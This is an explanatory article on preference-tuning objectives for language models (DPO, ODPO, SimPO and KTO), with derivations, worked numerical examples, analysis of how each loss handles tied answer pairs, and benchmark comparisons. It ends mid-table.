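# Binary preference objectives for aligning language models (DPO, ODPO, SimPO, KTO) and the effect of tied pairs

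## What does it mean to train a language model on preferences?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about answers, such as that answer A to a question is better than answer B. It comes late in training, once the model can already write fluently and respond to requests. Developers use it for qualities such as tone, helpfulness and tact, which are easier to recognise than to define. DPO, ODPO, SimPO and KTO are preference tuning methods that use labels with only two values, although people who compare two answers often find them about equally good.

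### From next-token prediction to preferences

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the base model further, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

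Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of that change. Developers collect requests with good answers and continue next-token training on them, counting only the errors on the answer's tokens. The model learns to imitate these answers, but the data include no worse answers to the same requests to show what it should avoid. Preference tuning adds those worse answers, and its feedback applies to an answer as a whole. It is also practical because, as Lambert notes, both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

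OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples and comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million fine-tuning examples and about a million preference pairs. Developers of leading models now combine preference tuning with further stages, most importantly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

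### The preference pair, and what "binary" covers

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels mean only that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, so both may be correct or both wrong.

A binary preference label often contains less information than the judgement behind it. In early work at Anthropic, annotators rated each pair of answers on an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other, and the researchers reduced each rating to a binary signal for training. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, starts from scores for individual answers. A common way to build pairs from it is to take the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. Both methods discard the size of the difference between the two answers unless someone stores it separately.

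For DPO, ODPO and SimPO, "binary" means that one of two answers is preferred. ODPO also uses how strongly it is preferred, but still requires a preferred answer. KTO doesn't need pairs. Its label marks a single answer as good or bad, much like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes clear pairs, whose two answers differ plainly in quality, from tied pairs, whose answers are very similar. An ordinary dataset labels one answer chosen and the other rejected in both kinds of pair, so a loss that receives only those labels has no information to distinguish tied pairs from clear ones.

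### The probability of a whole answer

All these methods need to know how probable an answer is under the model. The model gives a probability for each next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.09. This product shrinks very fast as answers get longer. For 200 tokens at 0.8 each, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. For the three-token answer, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, the natural logarithm of 0.09. For the 200-token answer, it is about −44.6, which a computer handles easily.

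Each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability unless the model gives that token a probability of 1. A long answer can therefore have a much lower log-probability than a short one without being worse. The four losses differ partly in how they handle this effect of length.

### Policy, reference policy, KL divergence and β

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, and its action is to write an answer. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model as it was when this training started, usually after supervised fine-tuning.

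The frozen copy is there to limit drift. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write, and any reward learned from them is reliable only near the kind of text that people or graders compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for a constraint. Their other reason is to preserve variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

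KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the drift. It is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference policy give every answer the same probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each 50%. If the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. Real answers contain many tokens, so the divergence can be much higher. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues set targets between 3 and 12 for a reinforcement-learning method. Researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of answers because there are too many possible answers to list.

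The parameter β sets the price of drift. The standard aim of preference tuning is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A KL divergence of 10 subtracts one unit of reward at β = 0.1 and five units at β = 0.5, so at the higher β the policy's answers must be much better to justify the same move. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

### The Bradley–Terry model

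Something has to connect rewards, which are numbers, with labels, which record only who won. Nearly always that is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward r and states the chance that the first beats the second:

P(first wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Here that probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it.

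| Reward gap | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The last column is empty because the model assigns no probability to ties. The second answer wins with probability σ(r₂ − r₁), and since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z, the two answers' probabilities of winning always sum to 1. Even when r₁ = r₂, the model predicts that a judge who compared the same two answers a hundred times would pick each about fifty times and never call them equal.

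Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that language-model training does not require the Bradley–Terry formula, which was a tool for matching players in games. A reward used for optimisation needs only to put answers in the right order, and other training objectives can achieve that. Their argument weakens the case for Bradley–Terry but does not directly help with ties, since a tied pair has no right order to recover.

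### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The reward model's loss on each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the label. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by one. It keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows but never reaches zero.

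In the second step, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty. Early work usually used PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The process takes a lot of compute because it keeps several models running and generates text throughout training. It is also prone to over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising after the actual quality of the answers has begun to fall.

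Direct methods train the policy without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward in the objective above can be rewritten in terms of the probabilities that the best policy and the reference policy give to an answer. The Bradley–Terry loss then applies to the policy itself, and training resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the many variants that followed to this simplicity and low cost.

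In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. Lambert reviewed later comparisons that held the data constant and puts direct methods slightly behind reinforcement learning. One suspected cause is that direct methods train on a fixed set of answers from earlier or different models, while reinforcement learning trains on answers from the current policy. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with direct methods, and considers the initial model and the data far more important than the choice of algorithm. If so, how tied pairs are handled could matter as much as the choice between DPO and SimPO, because it is a question about data as much as about losses.

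### How researchers measure the result

**Preference accuracy** is the share of held-out clear pairs for which the trained model assigns a higher reward to the better answer. Random guessing gives 50%. Preference accuracy measures only ranking, so a model that ranks other systems' answers well may still write poor ones. **RewardBench** is a public test of this kind that uses a fixed set of better and worse answers to chat, safety and reasoning prompts.

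**MT-Bench** scores a model's written answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, with 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics. GPT-4 usually marks each answer from 1 to 10, as in *GATEAU* (2024), a paper on selecting long training texts, and the score is the mean of the 160 marks. A lead of 0.1 between two models is therefore a difference of 16 points across the whole test.

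Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But when they showed GPT-4 two answers by the same model to the same question and then swapped the order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They also warn that marking answers one at a time may miss subtle differences. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) adds that MT-Bench covers only English and has so few questions that models may memorise them. Lambert places MT-Bench in the first phase of chatbot evaluation, before tests of reasoning and tool use took over. It is still usable for comparing small models that share a starting point, as long as readers give little weight to differences in the second decimal place.

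A **win rate** is the share of prompts on which a judge picks the model's answer over a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones; DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. The judge's instructions can reverse the result. When the same researchers compared DPO directly with PPO, human raters chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not.

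The last measure is a **curve of task performance against KL divergence**. A single score doesn't show how far the policy moved from the reference policy, so researchers train the same method several times with different values of β and plot each run's score against its KL divergence from the reference. The better method scores higher at the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used 22 runs and tested each every 100 training steps. Chen and colleagues, who use these curves to study ties, estimate each KL value from 256 sampled answers, so small differences in KL between two points mean little.

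## How do DPO, ODPO, SimPO and KTO turn a label into an update?

A preference label affects a model through a loss, a number that falls as the model agrees more with the labels. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In all four methods, that step raises the log-probability of some answers and lowers that of others. The methods differ in how strongly a given example affects the update and in what makes that effect shrink.

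The invented pair below illustrates the differences midway through training, when the policy has moved a little from the reference policy.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 50 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −80 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −82 | −49 |
| Log-ratio ρ (policy minus reference) | +2 | −1 |
| Policy's average log-probability per token | −0.8 | −1.0 |

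If the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected answer, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen answer and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one.

### DPO: from a KL penalty to a logistic loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. For one prompt x, with answers y drawn from the policy π, the aim is to maximise

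average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β gives an equivalent quantity to minimise:

average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference policy's probability scaled up for answers with a high reward. These scaled values don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

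π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a 50% probability. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

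The next step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example with β = 0.5, the first term is 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the worse one. The second term is 0.72 for both, which brings the totals back to 1 and 0.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every answer the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels, which leaves the reward margin:

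d = β × ρ_chosen − β × ρ_rejected

Each of the two terms is an answer's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training in the place of π* and chose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Since the Bradley–Terry probability of a label is σ(d), the loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(d)

This is the logistic regression loss. It depends on only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. With β = 0.1, the invented pair has d = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and a loss of 0.554.

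Dropping Z(x) also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent one with exactly the form of an implicit reward, as long as the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. A real network trained on a finite set of pairs only approximates this ideal case.

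The gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(−d) × [∇ log π(y_chosen | x) − ∇ log π(y_rejected | x)]

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−d) is the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, near 1 when the chosen answer's reward is much lower than the rejected answer's, and near 0 when it is much higher. The invented pair has a weight of 0.426, which is still close to the starting value of 0.5.

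Without this weight, training can ruin the model. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones with no weighting. On a summarisation task, the model wrote the word "when" over and over.

The reference policy does not appear inside the brackets, so it affects the update only through the weight. β also limits drift through the weight in practice. The weight falls below 0.05 once d reaches about 3, which requires a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 (ten times the difference in the invented pair) but only 6 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

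DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can be the same whether the chosen answer has become more or less likely. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 give a d of 0.3, and so do −1 and −4, but in the second case the policy is less likely to write the chosen answer than it was at the start.

### ODPO: an offset for strong preferences

A DPO label has the same effect whether the chosen answer was far better or barely better. Liu and colleagues list this as a key limitation of the method. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) give the example of a toxic answer, which an annotator will reject much more strongly than a slightly clumsy one. Developers often already have data on how strong each preference is. Meta, for instance, asked its annotators to choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly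 better / unsure".

ODPO subtracts an offset Δ from the margin:

L_ODPO = −log σ(d − Δ), where Δ = c × f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here f is an increasing function and c (α in the paper) sets the strength of the offset. The scores may come from people or from an automatic grader. When c = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's.

The justification for ODPO extends the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge perceives each answer's reward with random Gumbel noise. The probability that the first answer's noisy reward exceeds the second's is then σ(d). The probability that it exceeds the second's by more than Δ is σ(d − Δ), which ODPO maximises. If Δ is the same for every pair, σ(d − Δ) is also the probability of a win in the Rao–Kupper model, which Chen and colleagues use to represent ties.

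The pair's weight becomes σ(Δ − d). With an offset of 0.5, the invented pair has a loss of 0.798 and a weight of 0.550, compared with 0.554 and 0.426 under DPO. Its margin of 0.3 is positive but smaller than the offset, so ODPO makes a larger update.

Amini and colleagues used the logarithm for f in their main experiments, with c = 1. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so pairs with close scores get a negative offset. For the invented pair:

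| Score gap | Offset | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 1.65 | 0.50 | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.695 | 0.816 |

The scale of the scores therefore matters a great deal. On the seven-point human ratings that Amini and colleagues used for summaries, the smallest gap between unequal scores is one point, which gives an offset of zero, so no pair gets less weight than under DPO. In their experiment on film reviews, scores came from a sentiment classifier and ran from 0 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, so their offset was −0.69 or lower. Reviews with opposite sentiments differed by 1 to 2, giving offsets between 0 and 0.69.

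In that experiment, then, the logarithm did more to weaken updates from close pairs than to strengthen updates from clear ones. The paper is motivated by strong preferences, but a comparison of offset functions suggests that weakening updates from close pairs helps too. When Amini and colleagues used the raw score gap as the offset, which is never negative, ODPO still beat DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8. The logarithmic version reached the same reward at about 0.4. The two versions also treat large gaps differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of close pairs.

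### SimPO: average log-probability and no reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference policy, while generation uses only the policy. For example, a chosen and a rejected answer of 100 tokens each might have reference log-probabilities of −100 and −90. If training moves them to −98 and −91, the log-ratios are +2 and −1, so DPO's margin is positive, but the rejected answer is still more probable under the policy. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training on UltraFeedback, the policy gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

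Their remedy is to use the average log-probability itself as the reward:

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ(d − γ)

with d now the difference between the two SimPO rewards and γ a fixed target margin. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the invented pair has rewards of −1.6 and −2.0. The difference is 0.4, which falls 0.6 short of the target, so the loss is 1.04 and the weight, σ(γ − d), is 0.646.

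The division by length is essential. In the invented pair, the chosen answer has a total log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −50, mostly because the chosen answer is twice as long. A loss on totals would have to raise the chosen answer's probability enormously to rank it above the rejected one. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between its average log-probabilities and length was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO.

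DPO came out in between, at 0.59. It partly corrects for length, because a long answer also has a low log-probability under the reference policy, and subtracting that from the log-probability under the trained policy removes much of the effect. But DPO's gradient sums the contributions of all tokens, so long answers tend to influence the update more than short ones. SimPO's gradient divides each answer's contribution by its length.

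*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats the argument that SimPO's reward ranking is aligned with the likelihood ranking at generation time. This is true of the average log-probability per token, which some generation methods, such as beam search, use to rank candidates. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the probability of the whole answer determines how often the model writes it. In the invented pair, SimPO already ranks the chosen answer higher, although the policy is about e³⁰ times as likely to produce the exact text of the rejected one.

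SimPO includes a target margin γ because classifiers often generalise better when training separates the classes by a clear distance. The margin's effect depends on β. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight falls below one half only when the two averages differ by more than γ/β = 0.5. With the values Meng and colleagues chose for their four main set-ups, this threshold ranges from 0.12 to 0.8, so a good γ for one model may be poor for another. As γ increased, the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving, but the quality of generated answers rose and then fell.

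SimPO's β is around 2 and DPO's around 0.1, mainly because SimPO uses per-token averages, which are much smaller than the totals DPO uses. SimPO has no KL term, so its β doesn't set a penalty for drifting from the reference model, although Meng and colleagues found that a higher β still reduced the divergence somewhat. They attribute the low divergence in their experiments to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They also concede that without a constraint the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

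In return, SimPO saves computing resources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is the size of a second copy at one or two bytes per parameter. Meng and colleagues measured more modest savings on an 8-billion-parameter model, with about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the reference policy ran separately from training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, SimPO can also be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

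Like DPO's loss, SimPO's loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is one reason preference tuning often hurts performance in mathematics, where changing a single token can make a correct solution wrong.

### KTO: one answer at a time

Preference pairs are expensive because someone has to compare two answers to the same prompt. Ratings of single answers are far more plentiful, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a loss designed for them. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes.

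In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains. With the typical values that Kahneman and Tversky estimated, a gain of 10 has a subjective value of about 7.6 and a loss of 10 about −17. KTO applies the same idea to an answer's log-ratio ρ, with a reference point z₀:

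loss for a good answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))]

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))]

The logistic function replaces the original curve, which was numerically unstable in training. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers.

With β = 0.1, z₀ = 0.5 and both weights at 1, the chosen answer in the invented pair lies 1.5 above the reference point and the rejected one 1.5 below it, so each has a loss of 1 − σ(0.15), or about 0.46. KTO never compares the two directly, so they could be answers to different prompts.

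The reference point, z₀, is meant to be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Computing it properly would require new samples at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and use zero if the average is negative. For example, log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 would give z₀ = 0.5.

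Because of the reference point z₀, the policy has to make good answers more probable without also making unrelated text more probable. If training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio from 2 to 3 but also raises z₀ from 0.5 to 1.5, the answer is still 1.5 above the reference point and its loss hasn't changed. The program treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ affects only each example's weight.

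That strength is where KTO departs furthest from DPO. Writing s for σ(β(ρ − z₀)), the gradient for one answer is

± λ × β × s × (1 − s) × ∇ log π(y | x)

with a minus sign for a good answer and a plus sign for a bad one. The factor s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25, when the answer sits exactly at the reference point, and shrinks in both directions. Suppose a good answer has a log-ratio of −50. KTO's factor is about 0.006, so it almost ignores the example. A DPO pair that the policy has equally wrong, with d = −5, has a weight of 0.993.

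Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as useful protection against noise, since an example that contradicts everything else the policy has learned may have the wrong label. They acknowledge that KTO may also skip difficult examples that are correctly labeled. When that is a concern, they recommend a lower β and more passes through the data.

They also make a theoretical argument about disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference policy strongly favours B. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference policy favoured B by more than that, the trained policy still produces B more often than A. KTO's update, by contrast, moves towards A.

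The comparison is uneven because it sets DPO's final policy against the direction of a KTO step. DPO also moves towards A at first, but it stops at a finite point because the KL-regularised objective balances preference against closeness to the reference policy. A developer who thinks this balance is too cautious can lower β.

The psychology is the weaker part of the case for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. Their default of λ_D = λ_U = 1 also removes the extra weight on losses that prospect theory is known for. In practice, the weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. The recommended setting keeps λ_D × (number of good answers) between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U × (number of bad answers), so with ten bad answers for every good one, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. *MR-Align*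 (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses KTO and cites its tolerance of such imbalance.

KTO can also use existing preference data. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, marking the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. They call this naive, since the chosen answer may only be the better of two poor ones. If the answers have scores, a developer can instead mark those above a threshold as good and those below it as bad.

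### What each loss can do with two equal answers

**DPO** requires every pair to have a labelled winner. At the first training step, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every pair has d = 0 and a weight of 0.5, no matter how much its answers differ in quality. A larger d always lowers the loss, so training increases d even when the two answers are equally good and the choice of winner is arbitrary.

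A dataset can represent two answers as equally good only by including the pair twice, once with each answer preferred. If a share p of the labels favours the first answer, the total loss is lowest when the margin d is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 0.9 and zero for p = 0.5. At a margin of zero, the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two answers, even if those odds favour one of them.

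**SimPO** also requires a winner, and its target margin makes the initial update stronger. When two answers have the same average log-probability, the weight is σ(γ), which is 0.73 at γ = 1 and 0.83 at γ = 1.6. If a pair is labeled equally often in each direction, the updates again cancel at d = 0, but in SimPO this means the answers have equal average log-probabilities. The policy may have to move away from its starting point to make them equal.

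**ODPO** with a logarithmic offset can't use pairs with equal scores, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Amini and colleagues left such pairs out of their film-review and summarisation data. As the score gap shrinks towards zero, the offset goes to minus infinity and the pair's weight goes to zero, so this version almost ignores near-ties. If the offset is the raw gap instead, equal scores give Δ = 0 and the loss is the same as DPO's, which still requires someone to pick a winner.

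**KTO** is the only one of the four that can give both answers the same label. Training then raises the probability of both if they are labelled "good" and lowers it if they are labelled "bad". Matching labels mean that the answers are on the same side of a threshold, not that they are equally good. If both answers in the invented pair were labelled "good", each would have a factor of 0.249, and KTO would push them up with equal strength, without any pressure to close the gap between their log-ratios. An annotator who reports only a tie hasn't said whether the answers are good or bad, and KTO needs that label.

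Splitting a tied pair into one good and one bad answer for KTO again means choosing a winner arbitrarily. If the data include the pair equally often in each direction and λ_D = λ_U, Ethayarajh and colleagues' formula for contradictory labels reduces to a constant, so its gradient is zero for any policy. KTO would then make no update from the pair, whereas DPO would pull the policy's odds between the two answers back towards those of the reference policy.

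### What each method needs

All four methods also need a suitable learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO was usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO, so a comparison that uses the same rate for every method can put one of them at a disadvantage. The typical values below come from the original papers.

| | DPO | ODPO | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | Pair with a winner | Pair with a winner | Pair with a winner | Single answer marked good or bad |
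| Scores | No | Yes, and they must differ | No | No, though a threshold on scores can supply the labels |
| Reference policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parameters to tune | β (0.1 to 0.5) | β, the offset's strength c and its function f | β (2 to 2.5), γ (0.3 to 1.6) | β (0.01 to 0.5), λ_D and λ_U |

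## Which of the four works best when every pair has a clear winner?

None of the four is consistently best. The 2024 papers that introduced ODPO, SimPO and KTO each reported better results than DPO, sometimes by a wide margin. Later comparisons by other groups mostly found small gaps, and the ranking changed with the starting model, the tuning and the benchmark. Those comparisons leave out ODPO. Another comparison, on UltraFeedback and Chatarena, includes all four losses but also varies the share of tied pairs, so its results come later.

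Every pair in the tests below has a labelled winner, although the datasets probably contain some near-ties. The tests repeatedly use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (about 800 prompts) and Arena-Hard (about 500). Both measure win rates, with a language model as judge.

### The claims of 2024

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Amini and colleagues reported that ODPO beat DPO at controlling sentiment, reducing toxicity and summarising, especially when there were few preference pairs.

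Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on seven models, from Pythia 1.4B to Llama 30B. They trained the models on a mixture of three public feedback datasets, then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the answers that serve as targets in supervised fine-tuning. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO and DPO did about equally well. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the four Pythia models, the difference was not significant.

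Models trained with DPO without fine-tuning first wrote much longer answers, tended to ramble and invented whole conversations, whereas KTO kept answers at about their original length. This advantage of KTO matters less in practice because developers usually fine-tune first, which avoids most of the problem.

The largest gap between DPO and KTO was in mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and trained it with each method for one pass over UltraFeedback. The DPO model solved 40.0% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and the KTO model solved 53.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, DPO scored 44.1% and KTO 52.6%. KTO reached 50.0% on GSM8K even when trained on only one answer from each pair.

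A gap of 13.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison includes only one setting of DPO and several of KTO. KTO's GSM8K score ranged from 43% to 54% as β and the weight on good answers changed, so a different β might have helped DPO too.

The gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. Mistral 7B was trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations and ratings. Its answers beat the fine-tuning targets in 65.2% of comparisons after training with KTO and 60.0% after training with DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points either way, so they overlap.

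### The starting model can reverse the order

In their survey, Liu and colleagues compared DPO, KTO, SimPO and other losses on four starting models, following Meng and colleagues' set-up. They first fine-tuned the two base models on a set of conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback's existing answers, which came from other models. The two instruct models could already follow instructions, so they skipped the fine-tuning step and sampled new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from these models. The scores below are averages over six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

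| Starting model | Before preference tuning | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

KTO scored higher than DPO on both base models and lower on both instruct models. Training with any of the three losses slightly lowered the instruct models' scores on these tests.

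For Llama 3, the reversal comes from one test, IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. KTO scored 5.9 points above DPO on IFEval with the base model and 5.8 points below it with the instruct model. Averaged over the other five tests, the two losses differ by less than 0.2 points with either model. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so chance could produce a gap almost this large, and Liu and colleagues give no error bars.

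If the reversal is real, it has at least two possible causes. The instruct models had already had more training, and their preference pairs contained their own answers. A model's own answers are text it is likely to write, whereas training on other models' answers partly teaches it to rank text it would rarely produce. The four set-ups change both factors at once, so comparing them cannot show which one is responsible.

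Results from a reasoning model are just as mixed. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used DPO, KTO and SimPO as baselines for a method that retrains a model from the critical steps in its solutions. Each run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, and the scores are averages of three runs per loss. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, DPO raised accuracy from 71.6% to 82.4%, KTO to 77.2% and SimPO to 72.2%. On GSM8K, KTO led with 89.3%, while DPO scored 86.1%, slightly below the starting model. Over all seven tests, DPO averaged 53.9%, KTO 54.0% and SimPO 52.4%.

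### Tuning each loss separately narrows the gaps

A loss can look better simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the losses they compared it with. To avoid this, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran nearly equal hyperparameter searches for eight losses, including DPO and SimPO. For most combinations of model and task, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates, then compared each loss's best run. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

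The search was not perfectly even. For example, SimPO was tried with only one learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows percentage scores for four of the set-ups.

| Model and test | DPO | SimPO | APO-Zero | Best β for DPO | Best β for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries (win rate) | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
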